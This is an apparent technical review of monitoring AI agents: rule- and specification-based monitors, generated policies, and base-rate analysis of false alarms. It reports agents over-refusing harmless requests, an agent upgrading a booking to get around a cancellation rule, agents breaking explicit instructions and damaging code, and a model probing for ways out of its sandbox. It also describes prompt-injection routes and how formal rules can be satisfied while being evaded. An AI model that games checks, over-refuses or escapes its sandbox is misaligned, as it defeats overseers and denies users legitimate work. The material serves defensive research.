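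A monitor could classify a tool by what its code can do rather than by its name. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports a test of this approach that used a set of rules and a language model separately to approve or reject tools for an agent. Both rejected a harmless administrative tool because code analysis showed that it could start other programs, execute code and take screenshots. Malicious tools often have the same abilities, so abilities alone don't show whether a tool is dangerous.

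### When the harm is in the text

Kekatos and colleagues had the least success with R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. The five rules flagged 71 of the 301 unsafe records (23.6 percent) and 44 of the 270 safe ones (16.3 percent). Most of the unsafe records involve leaked private information, false information or dangerous advice. An agent that emails a patient the wrong dose of a medicine uses the same tool and writes to the same recipient as one that emails the right dose, so a rule about sending email must flag both messages or neither.

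Adding approvals and timestamps to the records wouldn't solve this, because the monitor has to understand the message. Sapien uses a language model to check some properties of this kind, but the model can misread a request. In one AgentDojo job, the user wanted to update a "standing order" for the rent, which the bank's data stored as a one-time payment. The model took the request too literally and rejected a legitimate update.

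Current models also misjudge harmless requests when they apply a complete written policy. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 as an agent with the policy in its instructions. In one set of tests, the agent refused 8.8 percent of harmless requests and carried out forbidden actions in 14.8 percent of the cases designed to provoke them. In another set, the rates were 9.2 and 13.2 percent.

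## Can specifications be written for agents that do many jobs?

Bowen and colleagues wrote about 30 rules for GlobalView, which was a single program, but an office agent may need different rules for every request. Current systems get their rules from four sources:

| Source | Main cost | Typical errors | Who checks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert writes them | The expert's time | Missing rules, wrong details | The expert |
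| A language model translates a written policy | Hours of review per policy | Lost conditions, or bans on steps the policy needs | A person, or a second model |
| A language model writes a policy for each request | A delay before each job | Wrong guesses about data it hasn't seen | Usually nobody |
| Software revises the rules after past runs | Collecting and labelling runs | Gaps wherever no past run exposed a fault | Tests on recorded runs |

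### Rules written by hand

Even experts may turn only part of an agent's policy into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes an earlier project in which researchers wrote code to enforce 23 of the 88 rules in a policy for an agent that handles medical records.

The rules that experts write can also be wrong. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote checks for the airline agent in τ²-Bench, the customer service simulation. Each check reads the airline's database before the agent changes anything and either allows the change or rejects it with a reason. The benchmark includes a correct solution for every task, so they could determine which rejections were right.

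| Rule | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only reservations that qualify | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Charge correctly for bags and never remove any | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The same people wrote all four rules from the same policy, yet the baggage rule was wrong 40 times out of 42. A company without a set of correct solutions would have to find such a fault through customer complaints or by reviewing rejections by hand.

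### Translating a written policy

Many companies already have written policies, and a language model can turn them into formal rules in minutes. The drafts that Yu and colleagues examined were often too strict. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports access rules that were too permissive. When a model translated policies in a single attempt, it got 62.5 percent of the prohibitions wrong. Some drafts contained no active rule against the forbidden action. The model also dropped the ownership condition from 60 percent of the policies that depended on one. A permission for "the assigned nurse", for example, can become a permission for every nurse.

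Mondl and colleagues added two checks. A program rejects drafts with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that have no effect, and a second language model compares the draft with the original text. They translated the 88-rule medical policy this way and replayed recorded runs through the result.

On the benchmark's original tasks, which contain no attack, the rules blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 handwritten ones. It could equally mean that an agent under these rules would hardly get anything done. The two rules that triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. Because the study only replayed recordings, it didn't measure how many tasks a live agent could still complete.

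*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a translation of the text into formal rules as correct if the two agree on every decision in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly because the text is ambiguous, so someone has to decide what the company meant.

### A new policy for each request

A company's policy says little about what one user wants on one afternoon. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have planted. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, with conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For "refund the person who sent me $50 last week", the policy might be:

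```
allow get_transactions
allow send_money when amount = 50
```

The model can't name the recipient until the agent has looked up the transactions. The model then proposes an updated policy, and a solver compares it with the old one. If the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval.

| Proposed update | Solver's result |
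|---|---|
| Allow `send_money` only to the person who sent the $50 | Narrowing |
| Later, also allow `send_money` to an account named in a planted email | Expansion |
| For the request "pay the bill in this file", allow `send_money` to the account in the bill | Expansion, if the first policy allowed only reading the file |

The solver can prove that a policy has become wider, but it can't determine whether the user would want that. It gives the same result for the legitimate bill and the planted email, so someone has to tell them apart. The guarantee is also only as strict as the first policy. If text planted in the transaction list led the model to name the attacker's account as the recipient of the $50, that update would narrow the policy, and Progent would apply it without requesting approval.

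Progent cut the share of successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another collection of prompt injections. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the figures don't show what the approval step adds. When the first policy was never updated, 2.5 percent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would rarely have been asked to approve one.

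Sapien writes more detailed policies, which can require, for example, that a payment match an earlier lookup, but these take longer to write. Tiffany and colleagues report that writing a policy on AgentDojo took 43 to 100 seconds per request, depending on the model, which was about two thirds of the total running time. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs across 32 applications, it took 148 seconds on average. Writing a plain list of permitted tools took 18 to 28 seconds.

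To measure the benefit of the extra time, they assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and checked whether the policy allows any series of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of the attacks, and the plain lists ruled out 83 to 87 percent. On the full Toolathlon set, where the attacks use the same tools as the job, Sapien's policies ruled out 65 percent and the plain lists 32 percent. A list of tools is therefore nearly as good as Sapien's policies when the attacker needs a tool that the job doesn't, but much worse when the job's own tools are enough for the attack.

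Nobody reads Sapien's policies before they take effect. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a compromise for a similar system, whose developers corrected the policies for ten tasks by hand, gave the model some of them as examples, and then checked the policies the model generated. They still expect some rules to be too strict and others too loose. Developers can check every policy by hand for a benchmark, but hardly for an assistant that gets a new request every few minutes.

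### Learning from past runs

*ActGov* (2026) describes a system in which a language model studies recorded runs and proposes changes to the rules. A rule is probably too strict if it would have blocked a harmless run, and a condition is probably missing if an attack got through. The changes take effect only if they pass a verification step.

Such revisions can repair mistakes like the baggage rule, but they can't test a rule in a situation that hasn't occurred in any run. Learning from attacks also loses part of the appeal of specifications, because somebody has to suffer the attack first, as with a signature. *ToolGuardian* recommends tests that don't depend on past runs, such as scenarios written by independent people and mutation tests, in which developers deliberately break a rule and check whether their other tests fail.

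### Giving a blocked agent another route

A blocked agent often fails the whole job, as Sapien's did on AgentDojo. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) aims to solve this by having the agent plan a permitted route before it starts.

Monitoring first requires formal rules, which are written in two steps. A language model drafts them from the company's policy and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts, and make sure every enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart. For example, one of the airline's formal rules requires that before a reservation is cancelled, a check of the same reservation has confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. This work took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 rules for the τ²-Bench airline, 33 for its shop and 41 for Toolathlon.

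For each task, the agent's model then writes a plan as a graph, with steps as nodes and conditions on the branches. A verification program checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules. Suppose the plan is to look up a reservation, check that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. The program rejects this plan because it doesn't check whether any flight segments have already been flown. The model can revise a rejected plan up to eight times.

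While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the same rules. If it blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan, which Soteria displays as a flowchart of the remaining steps, and take another branch.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. Their baselines were an agent without a monitor, a language model that judges each call (NeMo Guardrails), AgentSpec, and another rule-based monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts. These are averages over the four models:

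| Benchmark | Tasks | No monitor, completed | No monitor, completed without a violation | AgentSpec, completed without a violation | Soteria, completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 55.5% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 70.0% |
| Shop | 114 | 39.3% | 33.1% | 29.8% | 56.8% |
| Toolathlon | 43 | 18.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 14.0% |

Soteria's reported success rate averages 46.9 percent, 1.7 times the best baselines' 27.5 percent. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any rules. If every completed task counts, the best baselines average 40.4 percent and the ratio falls to about 1.2. On Toolathlon, agents without a monitor completed more tasks than agents with Soteria. The airline result is also less certain than a single run suggests. In five repetitions with GPT-5.4 mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec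 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Soteria had no violations in any test, but He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces by blocking actions. The result therefore shows that the monitor works but doesn't show that the rules are right. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

Whether a monitor catches a violation can depend on exactly what its rules check. In one airline task, an agent without a monitor upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The policy doesn't permit this workaround, according to He and colleagues, but the benchmark gave the agent full credit because the final database was as expected. The researchers' formal rule checks only whether an earlier lookup showed business class. An agent that upgraded, looked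 the reservation up again, checked for flown segments and cancelled would apparently satisfy it.

### Do checks before an action raise task success?

Reddy and colleagues found that blocking calls that broke their four airline rules raised a GPT-4o mini agent's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error, after which the task can no longer succeed. Rejecting the call gives the agent a chance to do something else.

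A few months later, Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested checks on the same benchmark and found no significant effect.

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 airline, plus 8 shop tasks for comparison | 50 airline, 40 shop |
| Agents | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
| Airline runs per model, with and without checks | 250 each, then 750 each for GPT-4o mini | 150 each |
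| The check | Four fixed rules that read the database | A language model that reads extracts from the conversation |
| After a rejection | The agent gets the reason and continues | Up to two new attempts, then the run ends |
| Measure of success | The final database is correct | The agent changed data if, and only if, the task called for it |
| Result | 29.6% to 42.0%, then 30.8% to 43.1% (GPT-4o mini); 61.2% to 71.6% (GPT-5.2) | No significant difference for either model |

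The most important difference is what does the checking. Im's verifier was GPT-4.1 mini, which received at most the first 800 characters of each message. In one shop task, the agent tried to change a pending order, which the policy allows. The order's status began at character 950, so the verifier didn't receive it and rejected the change five times, and the run ended with nothing done. Fifty-nine percent of the shop's tool results were longer than 800 characters. Im confirmed the defect in two runs but did not measure how many others it affected. A fixed rule that reads the status from the database can't fail in this way, though it can fail as the baggage rule did.

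Im was also less likely to detect a benefit, because three runs per task could easily miss a moderate effect. For GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, 11 forbidden changes occurred only without the checks and 4 only with them. This difference is in the same direction as Reddy and colleagues' result but could be due to chance.

The evidence from Reddy and colleagues has weaknesses. They wrote the rules and tested them on the same 50 tasks, and the second round repeated those tasks. They put GPT-5.2 through the full design only once, with five runs per task. Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation rule. In a larger set of five rules, it was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate.

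Neither study found a benefit in the shop. The shop's tools already block most forbidden changes, and when Im ran agents without checks, they made forbidden changes in only 0.8 percent of shop runs, compared with 19.3 percent of airline runs. In He and colleagues' results, AgentSpec on average raised rule-abiding success for the airline and lowered it for the shop. Soteria did raise success in the shop, but apparently more by guiding the agents than by blocking them. Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 made the required change in only 57 percent of the shop tasks that needed one, often handing the customer to a human instead, but it always made the change when it had a plan.

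### When the cost is worth bearing

Writing rules is most worthwhile when many runs share one policy. An airline's cancellation rules may take a few hours to write, but they apply to every later cancellation, whereas a policy for a single request is used only once. The hours that He and colleagues report are probably a low estimate, because they specialize in formal verification and used a benchmark whose fares and tools never change.

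The rule should also cover something the tool doesn't already refuse and the monitor can check using reliable data. If the company controls the tool, building the rule into it is simpler than adding a monitor. The cancellation rule met both conditions and was more useful than the other three combined, which is a reason to start with the few actions that do the most damage and to test each rule on recorded harmless runs before letting it block anything.

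For an assistant whose jobs rarely repeat, generated policies are the only practical source of specifications. A minute's delay is easier to justify before an agent moves money than before it summarises a document. Progent lets an organisation add fixed rules that a generated policy can't override, so a person can write the rules for payments once and let the model generate the rest.

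## Why are most alarms false when attacks are rare?

Even a carefully written rule raises some false alarms. The share of its alarms that are false also depends on how often agents misbehave, which the rule's writer doesn't control.

Let H stand for "the run is harmful" and A for "the monitor raises an alarm". There are two ways to write the probability that both hold for the same run:

`P(A) × P(H given A) = P(H) × P(A given H)`

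Dividing both sides by P(A) gives Bayes' theorem, with precision, P(H given A), alone on the left. Every alarm comes from either a harmful run or a harmless one, so P(A) is the sum of those two cases. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the theorem becomes:

`precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)`

The two terms below the line are the true alarms and the false alarms, each as a share of all runs. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an alarm is true:

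`odds that an alarm is true = b / (1 − b) × d / f`

The factor b / (1 − b) is the odds that a run is harmful before we know whether the monitor raised an alarm. The factor d / f, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability that a harmful run raises an alarm divided by the probability that a harmless run does.

The known-payee rule has a likelihood ratio of 2.9. In the banking recordings, the odds that a run was an attack were 23 to 1 before an alarm and about 67 to 1 after one. At a bank with one harmful run for every 1,000 harmless ones, the same rule would raise about 340 false alarms for each true one. It would need a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for half of its alarms to be true.

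### A small Unix site

People tend to forget the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being sick.

He then imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. If every ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions.

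| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58.3% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |

Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 percent hardly changes the precision, which is the share of alarms that are real attacks, but a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 makes it very low. A detection rate can't exceed 100 percent, so going from 50 percent to perfect detection only doubles the odds that an alarm is real. False alarm rates, however, differ between detectors by factors of hundreds or thousands. Axelsson therefore calls the false alarm rate the limiting factor.

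He next compared seven published results with a target of 70 percent detection at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Two anomaly detectors based on statistics of past behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, as did two of the three systems he took from the DARPA evaluation. The best DARPA system, which used signatures, came close to the target. So did two detectors that Warrender and colleagues had trained on the requests that Unix programs make to the operating system. At his imaginary site, the weaker detectors' precision would have ranged from about 0.15 percent to 15 percent.

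Axelsson concluded that anomaly detection may still need much improvement and that the picture for signature detection was less clear. This contrast depends partly on how he classified the detectors. He reports that Warrender and colleagues trained their programs on normal sequences of requests, as Hofmeyr and colleagues did with their anomaly detector, but also on intrusions, so the programs don't clearly belong to either group.

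Axelsson's comparison included no monitor based on specifications. However, an earlier version of the article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), used the term "policy detection" for any method that decides in advance what is undesirable, including one that forbids everything not explicitly permitted. Axelsson doubted that even policy detection could meet the target. He advised designers to leave out any rule with even a remote chance of reacting to harmless activity, including activity that nobody knew about when they wrote the rule. This advice is hard to follow when writing a specification, because a specification flags anything unforeseen.

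The target rests on guesses, because Axelsson had no measurements of how often intrusions happen and calls his probabilities subjective. His model assumes that all intrusions are alike and have the same length. He also used the most favorable figure wherever a study reported a range, and US export restrictions kept him from examining the DARPA data. He concludes that proving detectors can't meet such standards would take as much work as proving they can. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

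### A million agent runs

In this example, a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 100 are harmful. This base rate is invented for illustration. The general rules in the table have the rates that Kekatos and colleagues measured for their five rules on AgentDojo, and the other rates are also invented.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
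|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 70.1% | 29.3% | 70 | 293,000 | 0.02% |
| More selective monitor | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Monitor with half its alarms true | 70% | 0.007% | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| Very narrow signature | 10% | 0.0001% | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The general rules catch 20 more harmful runs than the more selective monitor but raise 292,000 more false alarms. To detect 70 percent of harmful runs with 50 percent precision, a monitor can raise false alarms on only about 7 in 100,000 harmless runs.

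A signature writer can cut false alarms to 7 in every 100,000 harmless runs by narrowing the signature and accepting more misses. A specification writer has to permit the other 99,993 runs while still forbidding most harmful ones. That may be feasible for the finger daemon, but it looks very difficult for an office agent.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, half of a monitor's alarms are true only if its likelihood ratio is about 10,000. The monitors from the earlier sections have ratios far below that.

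| Monitor | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 1 in 100 is harmful | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | 2.4 | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| VIGIL | 9.6 | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| Tether | 21 | 18% | 0.2% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 208 | 68% | 2% |

The table shows how much a monitor's precision depends on the base rate. Auto mode, for example, would be quite precise if one call in a hundred were harmful. The table can't be used to rank the monitors, because the ratios come from different tests and the one for auto mode is for single tool calls.

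Even if a monitor met the standard, it would be hard to prove this by testing. A tester would need about 43,000 harmless runs with no false alarms to show with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 7 in 100,000. The GPT-4o recordings from AgentDojo contain only 123 harmless runs.

### Test sets full of attacks

Published precision figures usually come from tests in which harmful runs are common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97 to 99 percent for a detector of failed runs, but 144 of the 165 runs in the test had failed. The paper also calculates that, at a setting that catches 63 percent of failed runs and flags 10 percent of successful ones, precision would be 25 percent if one run in 20 failed and 6 percent if one in 100 did.

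*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless runs, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Some newer work accounts for the base rate. For example, *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calculates precision for a chosen base rate.

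Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector that, in their tests, scored an attacked run above a harmless one 88 percent of the time. If 2 percent of runs were attacked, it would still raise 12 false alarms for each true one, a precision of 7.6 percent. The false alarm rate also depends on the workload as well as the monitor. Precision would be 11.7 percent if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9 percent if they were all "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easily mistaken for attacks.

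They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta has released. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set, so it is closer to a specification than to a signature. These are its results with two language models on AgentDojo and on AgentDrift, a set of artificial traces:

| Language model and test set | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
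|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

With Claude, the false alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo. Someone who had tested the monitor only on AgentDojo would expect about two false alarms for each true one, but would get more than 17 on tasks like AgentDrift's.

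A perfect false-alarm score can also be misleading. A detector based on word frequencies raised no false alarms on 825 harmless AgentDrift runs. Abbasi and colleagues found that it had learned wording specific to the program that generated the runs, and it did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

### Runs and calls

A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent flags far more harmless runs if it applies to each tool call than if it applies to each run. Over a run of 200 independent calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. In the illustrative company, about 181,000 harmless runs a day would be flagged, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.1 percent per run.

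Counting by run instead of by call also overstates the detection rate. If each harmful run contains one harmful call and the monitor catches half of those calls, it will raise an alarm in about 59 of the 100 harmful runs. In nine of those 59, however, only a harmless call triggered the alarm, so an investigator may look at the wrong call and find nothing.

Calls are not really independent, because an agent that runs the same script all afternoon may trigger the same false alarm fifty times. The share of runs with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if the alarms fell in as few runs as possible, to 20 percent, if no run had more than one.

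Figures from real use fall between such extremes. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent per call for Claude Code's auto mode. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 6,000 programming sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If false alarms were independent across calls, about 21 percent of such sessions would contain at least one. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions contain a block of any kind, true or false. This share may be lower because false alarms cluster in some sessions or because Gusto's sessions are shorter. Auto mode also lets many routine calls through without consulting the monitor.

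Axelsson's result depends on his choice of unit, and he acknowledges that how to choose it is an unsolved problem. If his detector judged each record separately instead of in groups of ten, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms a day instead of one. A security officer who treated all the alarms from one intrusion as a single case would then have two real cases and ten false ones a day.

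### How rare is misbehaviour in practice?

A company that wants to replace the invented base rate with a measured one has little data to use. The best counts are of prompt injections on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found matches on 20,350 pages and, after checking them, confirmed planted instructions on 9,676.

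The list of phrases is a signature, and it did very well by Axelsson's standard, flagging fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless pages. But planted instructions were so rare that just over half of the flagged pages were still false alarms. Nobody knows the list's detection rate, because the search couldn't find instructions that were worded differently.

Google searched the same public archive of web pages. It reports that a naive search returns mostly harmless text, such as research papers and teaching material about prompt injection, and that malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. That increase multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by only 1.32.

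A planted instruction leads to a harmful run only if the agent obeys it. When Khodayari and colleagues tried such instructions on 13 models, the models obeyed at most 8 percent of the time. But agents don't visit web pages at random, and an attacker can send an email directly to an inbox that an agent reads.

Tang and colleagues studied misbehaviour without an attacker by searching 20,574 real programming sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

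| What the researchers counted | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages with a planted instruction | 9,676 | 1.2 billion pages | 1 in 124,000 |
| Incidents in Claude's cybersecurity tests | 3 | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | 20,574 sessions | 1 in 1,900 |
| Any damage to code or systems | 1,372 | 20,574 sessions | 1 in 15 |
| Any episode in which a developer objected | 16,118 | 20,574 sessions | 78 per 100 |

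None of these rates is the share of runs in which an outsider takes control of a deployed agent, which is the figure a bank would want. They also depend on the denominator. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the total at four. Dividing by that larger number of transcripts would make the incidents look thousands of times rarer, even though the models' behavior had not changed.

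Developer supervision may partly explain the low rate of lasting damage in the programming sessions. In 91 percent of the episodes with a visible resolution, the developer had to push back. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as agents do more of their work in the background.

Anthropic has published figures that approximate the precision of its safety flags. In May and June 2026, it took programming sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged and had a model grade them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm of this kind, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 2.4 percent of the flagged sessions that used auto mode and 6.3 percent of those in which users approved actions by hand. More than nine in ten flagged sessions therefore contained no serious harm of this kind, although the pipeline may have flagged many of them for other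 good reasons.

The rarity of attacks also makes detection rates harder to measure. OpenAI tests the safety of Auto-review, its counterpart to auto mode, partly on artificial cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Precision calculated from such tests is based on harmless actions from real work and invented harmful ones, and real misbehaviour may be easier or harder to catch than the invented kind.

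### Where the argument is weaker

How many alarms are false depends on what the monitor is supposed to find. A developer who told an agent to leave the database alone will want to know if it didn't, even if nothing broke. Tang and colleagues found that agents broke an explicit instruction of this kind in 38 percent of the episodes they studied. A monitor with a 50 percent detection rate and a 0.1 percent false alarm rate would have a precision of 21 percent if only damage that is hard to reverse counted, and 97 percent if any damage did. These figures assume that each damaging episode happened in a separate session.

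Counting policy breaches as true alarms, even when they are not attacks, particularly helps specification monitors because they report such breaches. It can also hide the false-alarm problem. If every departure from the specification counts as a true alarm, precision is 100 percent by definition, even when the specification is wrong and the agent has only paid a new supplier. The building-control operators at Twente found alerts useful although none was an attack, but they looked at the alerts before making that judgment.

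Many false alarms may also share a few causes. The draft rule that blocked 47 of 49 payment requests at the phone company contained a single mistake, and correcting it would remove all 47 false alarms. When Khodayari and colleagues checked their matches, they used such repetition by giving one label to each group of pages with the same structure and topic. The 293,000 false alarms in the illustration would not each need a separate investigation.

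To bring a false alarm rate of 29.3 percent down to 0.007 percent, though, corrections would have to remove all but one in about 4,200 false alarms without losing any detection. The repair to the payment rule removed fewer than half of its false alarms and let more attacks through. Repetition helps most in repetitive work, such as customer service, and least for a general assistant.

Misbehaviour by an AI model may also be less rare than intrusions were at a Unix site. Human intruders act separately, but a company may run the same model a million times a day, and a flaw can show up in every run that meets the same situation. OpenAI says its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but a new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

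An average base rate can hide such episodes. Suppose the illustrative company's 100 harmful runs a day are a yearly average, and a faulty update caused all 36,500 of the year's harmful runs on one day. Every alarm on the other 364 days would be false, but on that day the monitor with 50 percent detection and a 0.1 percent false alarm rate would raise about 18,250 true alarms and 960 false ones, a precision of 95 percent.

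Milder clustering makes less difference. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, the chance of a misaligned session was 52 percent if the previous session in the same project had been misaligned, and 34 percent otherwise. A misaligned previous session therefore roughly doubles the odds that an alarm is true, which is a small gain when the shortfall is a factor of a thousand.

Precision matters less when a false alarm does little harm. Axelsson pictured a single security officer who would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Auto mode blocks the flagged call and tells the agent why, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry, according to Anthropic. OpenAI reports that its programming agent Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's refusals.

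At a precision of 4.8 percent, there are about 20 false alarms for each true one, so automatic blocking is worthwhile if preventing one harmful action matters more than avoiding 20 retries, as it clearly does for a theft. The five general rules produce 4,200 false alarms for each true one. Blocking on them might still be worthwhile if the theft were large enough, but it would interrupt 29 percent of the legitimate runs, and an agent can't always find another way to pay a bill.

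## How should the two be combined, and who handles the alarms?

A company that uses both a signature monitor and a specification monitor needs a rule for when they disagree. It can raise an alarm when either monitor flags a run, or only when both do.

Suppose the illustrative company, with 1,000,000 agent runs a day of which 100 are harmful, has a signature monitor that detects 60 percent of harmful runs and flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Its specification monitor detects 80 percent and flags 2 percent. All four rates are invented. If the two monitors make their errors independently, a typical day looks like this:

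| The company raises an alarm when | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the signature monitor flags the run | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| the specification monitor flags the run | 80 | 20,000 | 0.4% |
| either monitor flags the run | 92 | 21,000 | 0.4% |
| both monitors flag the run | 48 | 20 | 71% |

Accepting an alarm from either monitor misses only the attacks that both miss, which is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent of attacks. Requiring alarms from both reduces the probability of a false alarm on a harmless run to 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000.

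If the two monitors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The signature monitor's ratio is 600 and the specification monitor's is 40, so an alarm from both has a ratio of 24,000. At this base rate, a ratio of about 10,000 is needed for half of the alarms to be true, and none of the agent monitors compared earlier came near that on its own.

But requiring both monitors to raise an alarm gives up the specification's advantage on novel attacks, because the pair can't detect more than the weaker monitor does. Holm conservatively estimated that Snort's signatures detected 8.2 percent of zero-day attacks. If the signature monitor detected the same share of new attacks against agents, the pair would catch at most 8.2 percent of them, however good the specification was. Accepting an alarm from either monitor would catch at least as many as the specification alone.

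### When both monitors make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that the two monitors' errors are independent. A new supplier's first invoice might come with a page of payment instructions. The signature monitor could wrongly flag the instructions as a prompt injection, and the specification monitor would flag the unknown payee. Attacks can also evade both monitors, as the known supplier's request to pay a settled invoice did.

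Suppose that half of the harmless runs that trigger the signature monitor also trigger the specification monitor, and that the two detect 55 of the same harmful runs instead of 48. Each monitor has the same rates as before, but the combinations change:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Either: true alarms | 92 | 85 |
| Either: false alarms | 21,000 | 20,500 |
| Both: true alarms | 48 | 55 |
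| Both: false alarms | 20 | 500 |
| Both: precision | 71% | 9.9% |

The totals obey a simple identity:

`alarms from either = signature alarms + specification alarms − alarms from both`

Every extra run on which the monitors agree therefore moves one alarm from "either" to "both". These shifts barely change a total of 21,000 false alarms, but they greatly change a total of 20.

From the monitors' separate false alarm rates, the company can tell only that requiring both monitors to agree would leave between zero and 1,000 false alarms a day. To find the actual number, it has to run both on the same harmless traffic and count the false alarms they share. Two language models with similar prompts would probably share more mistakes than a text classifier and a rule about account numbers.

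### A cheap check before an expensive one

A company that requires both alarms can use the second monitor only on the runs that the first one flags. Suppose the second monitor is a language model that reads the whole trace at ten cents per run. Reading all 1,000,000 runs would cost $100,000 a day, but reading only the 20,000 or so that the specification flags would cost about $2,000. The final alarms are the same either way, because a run that the specification passes could never have triggered both.

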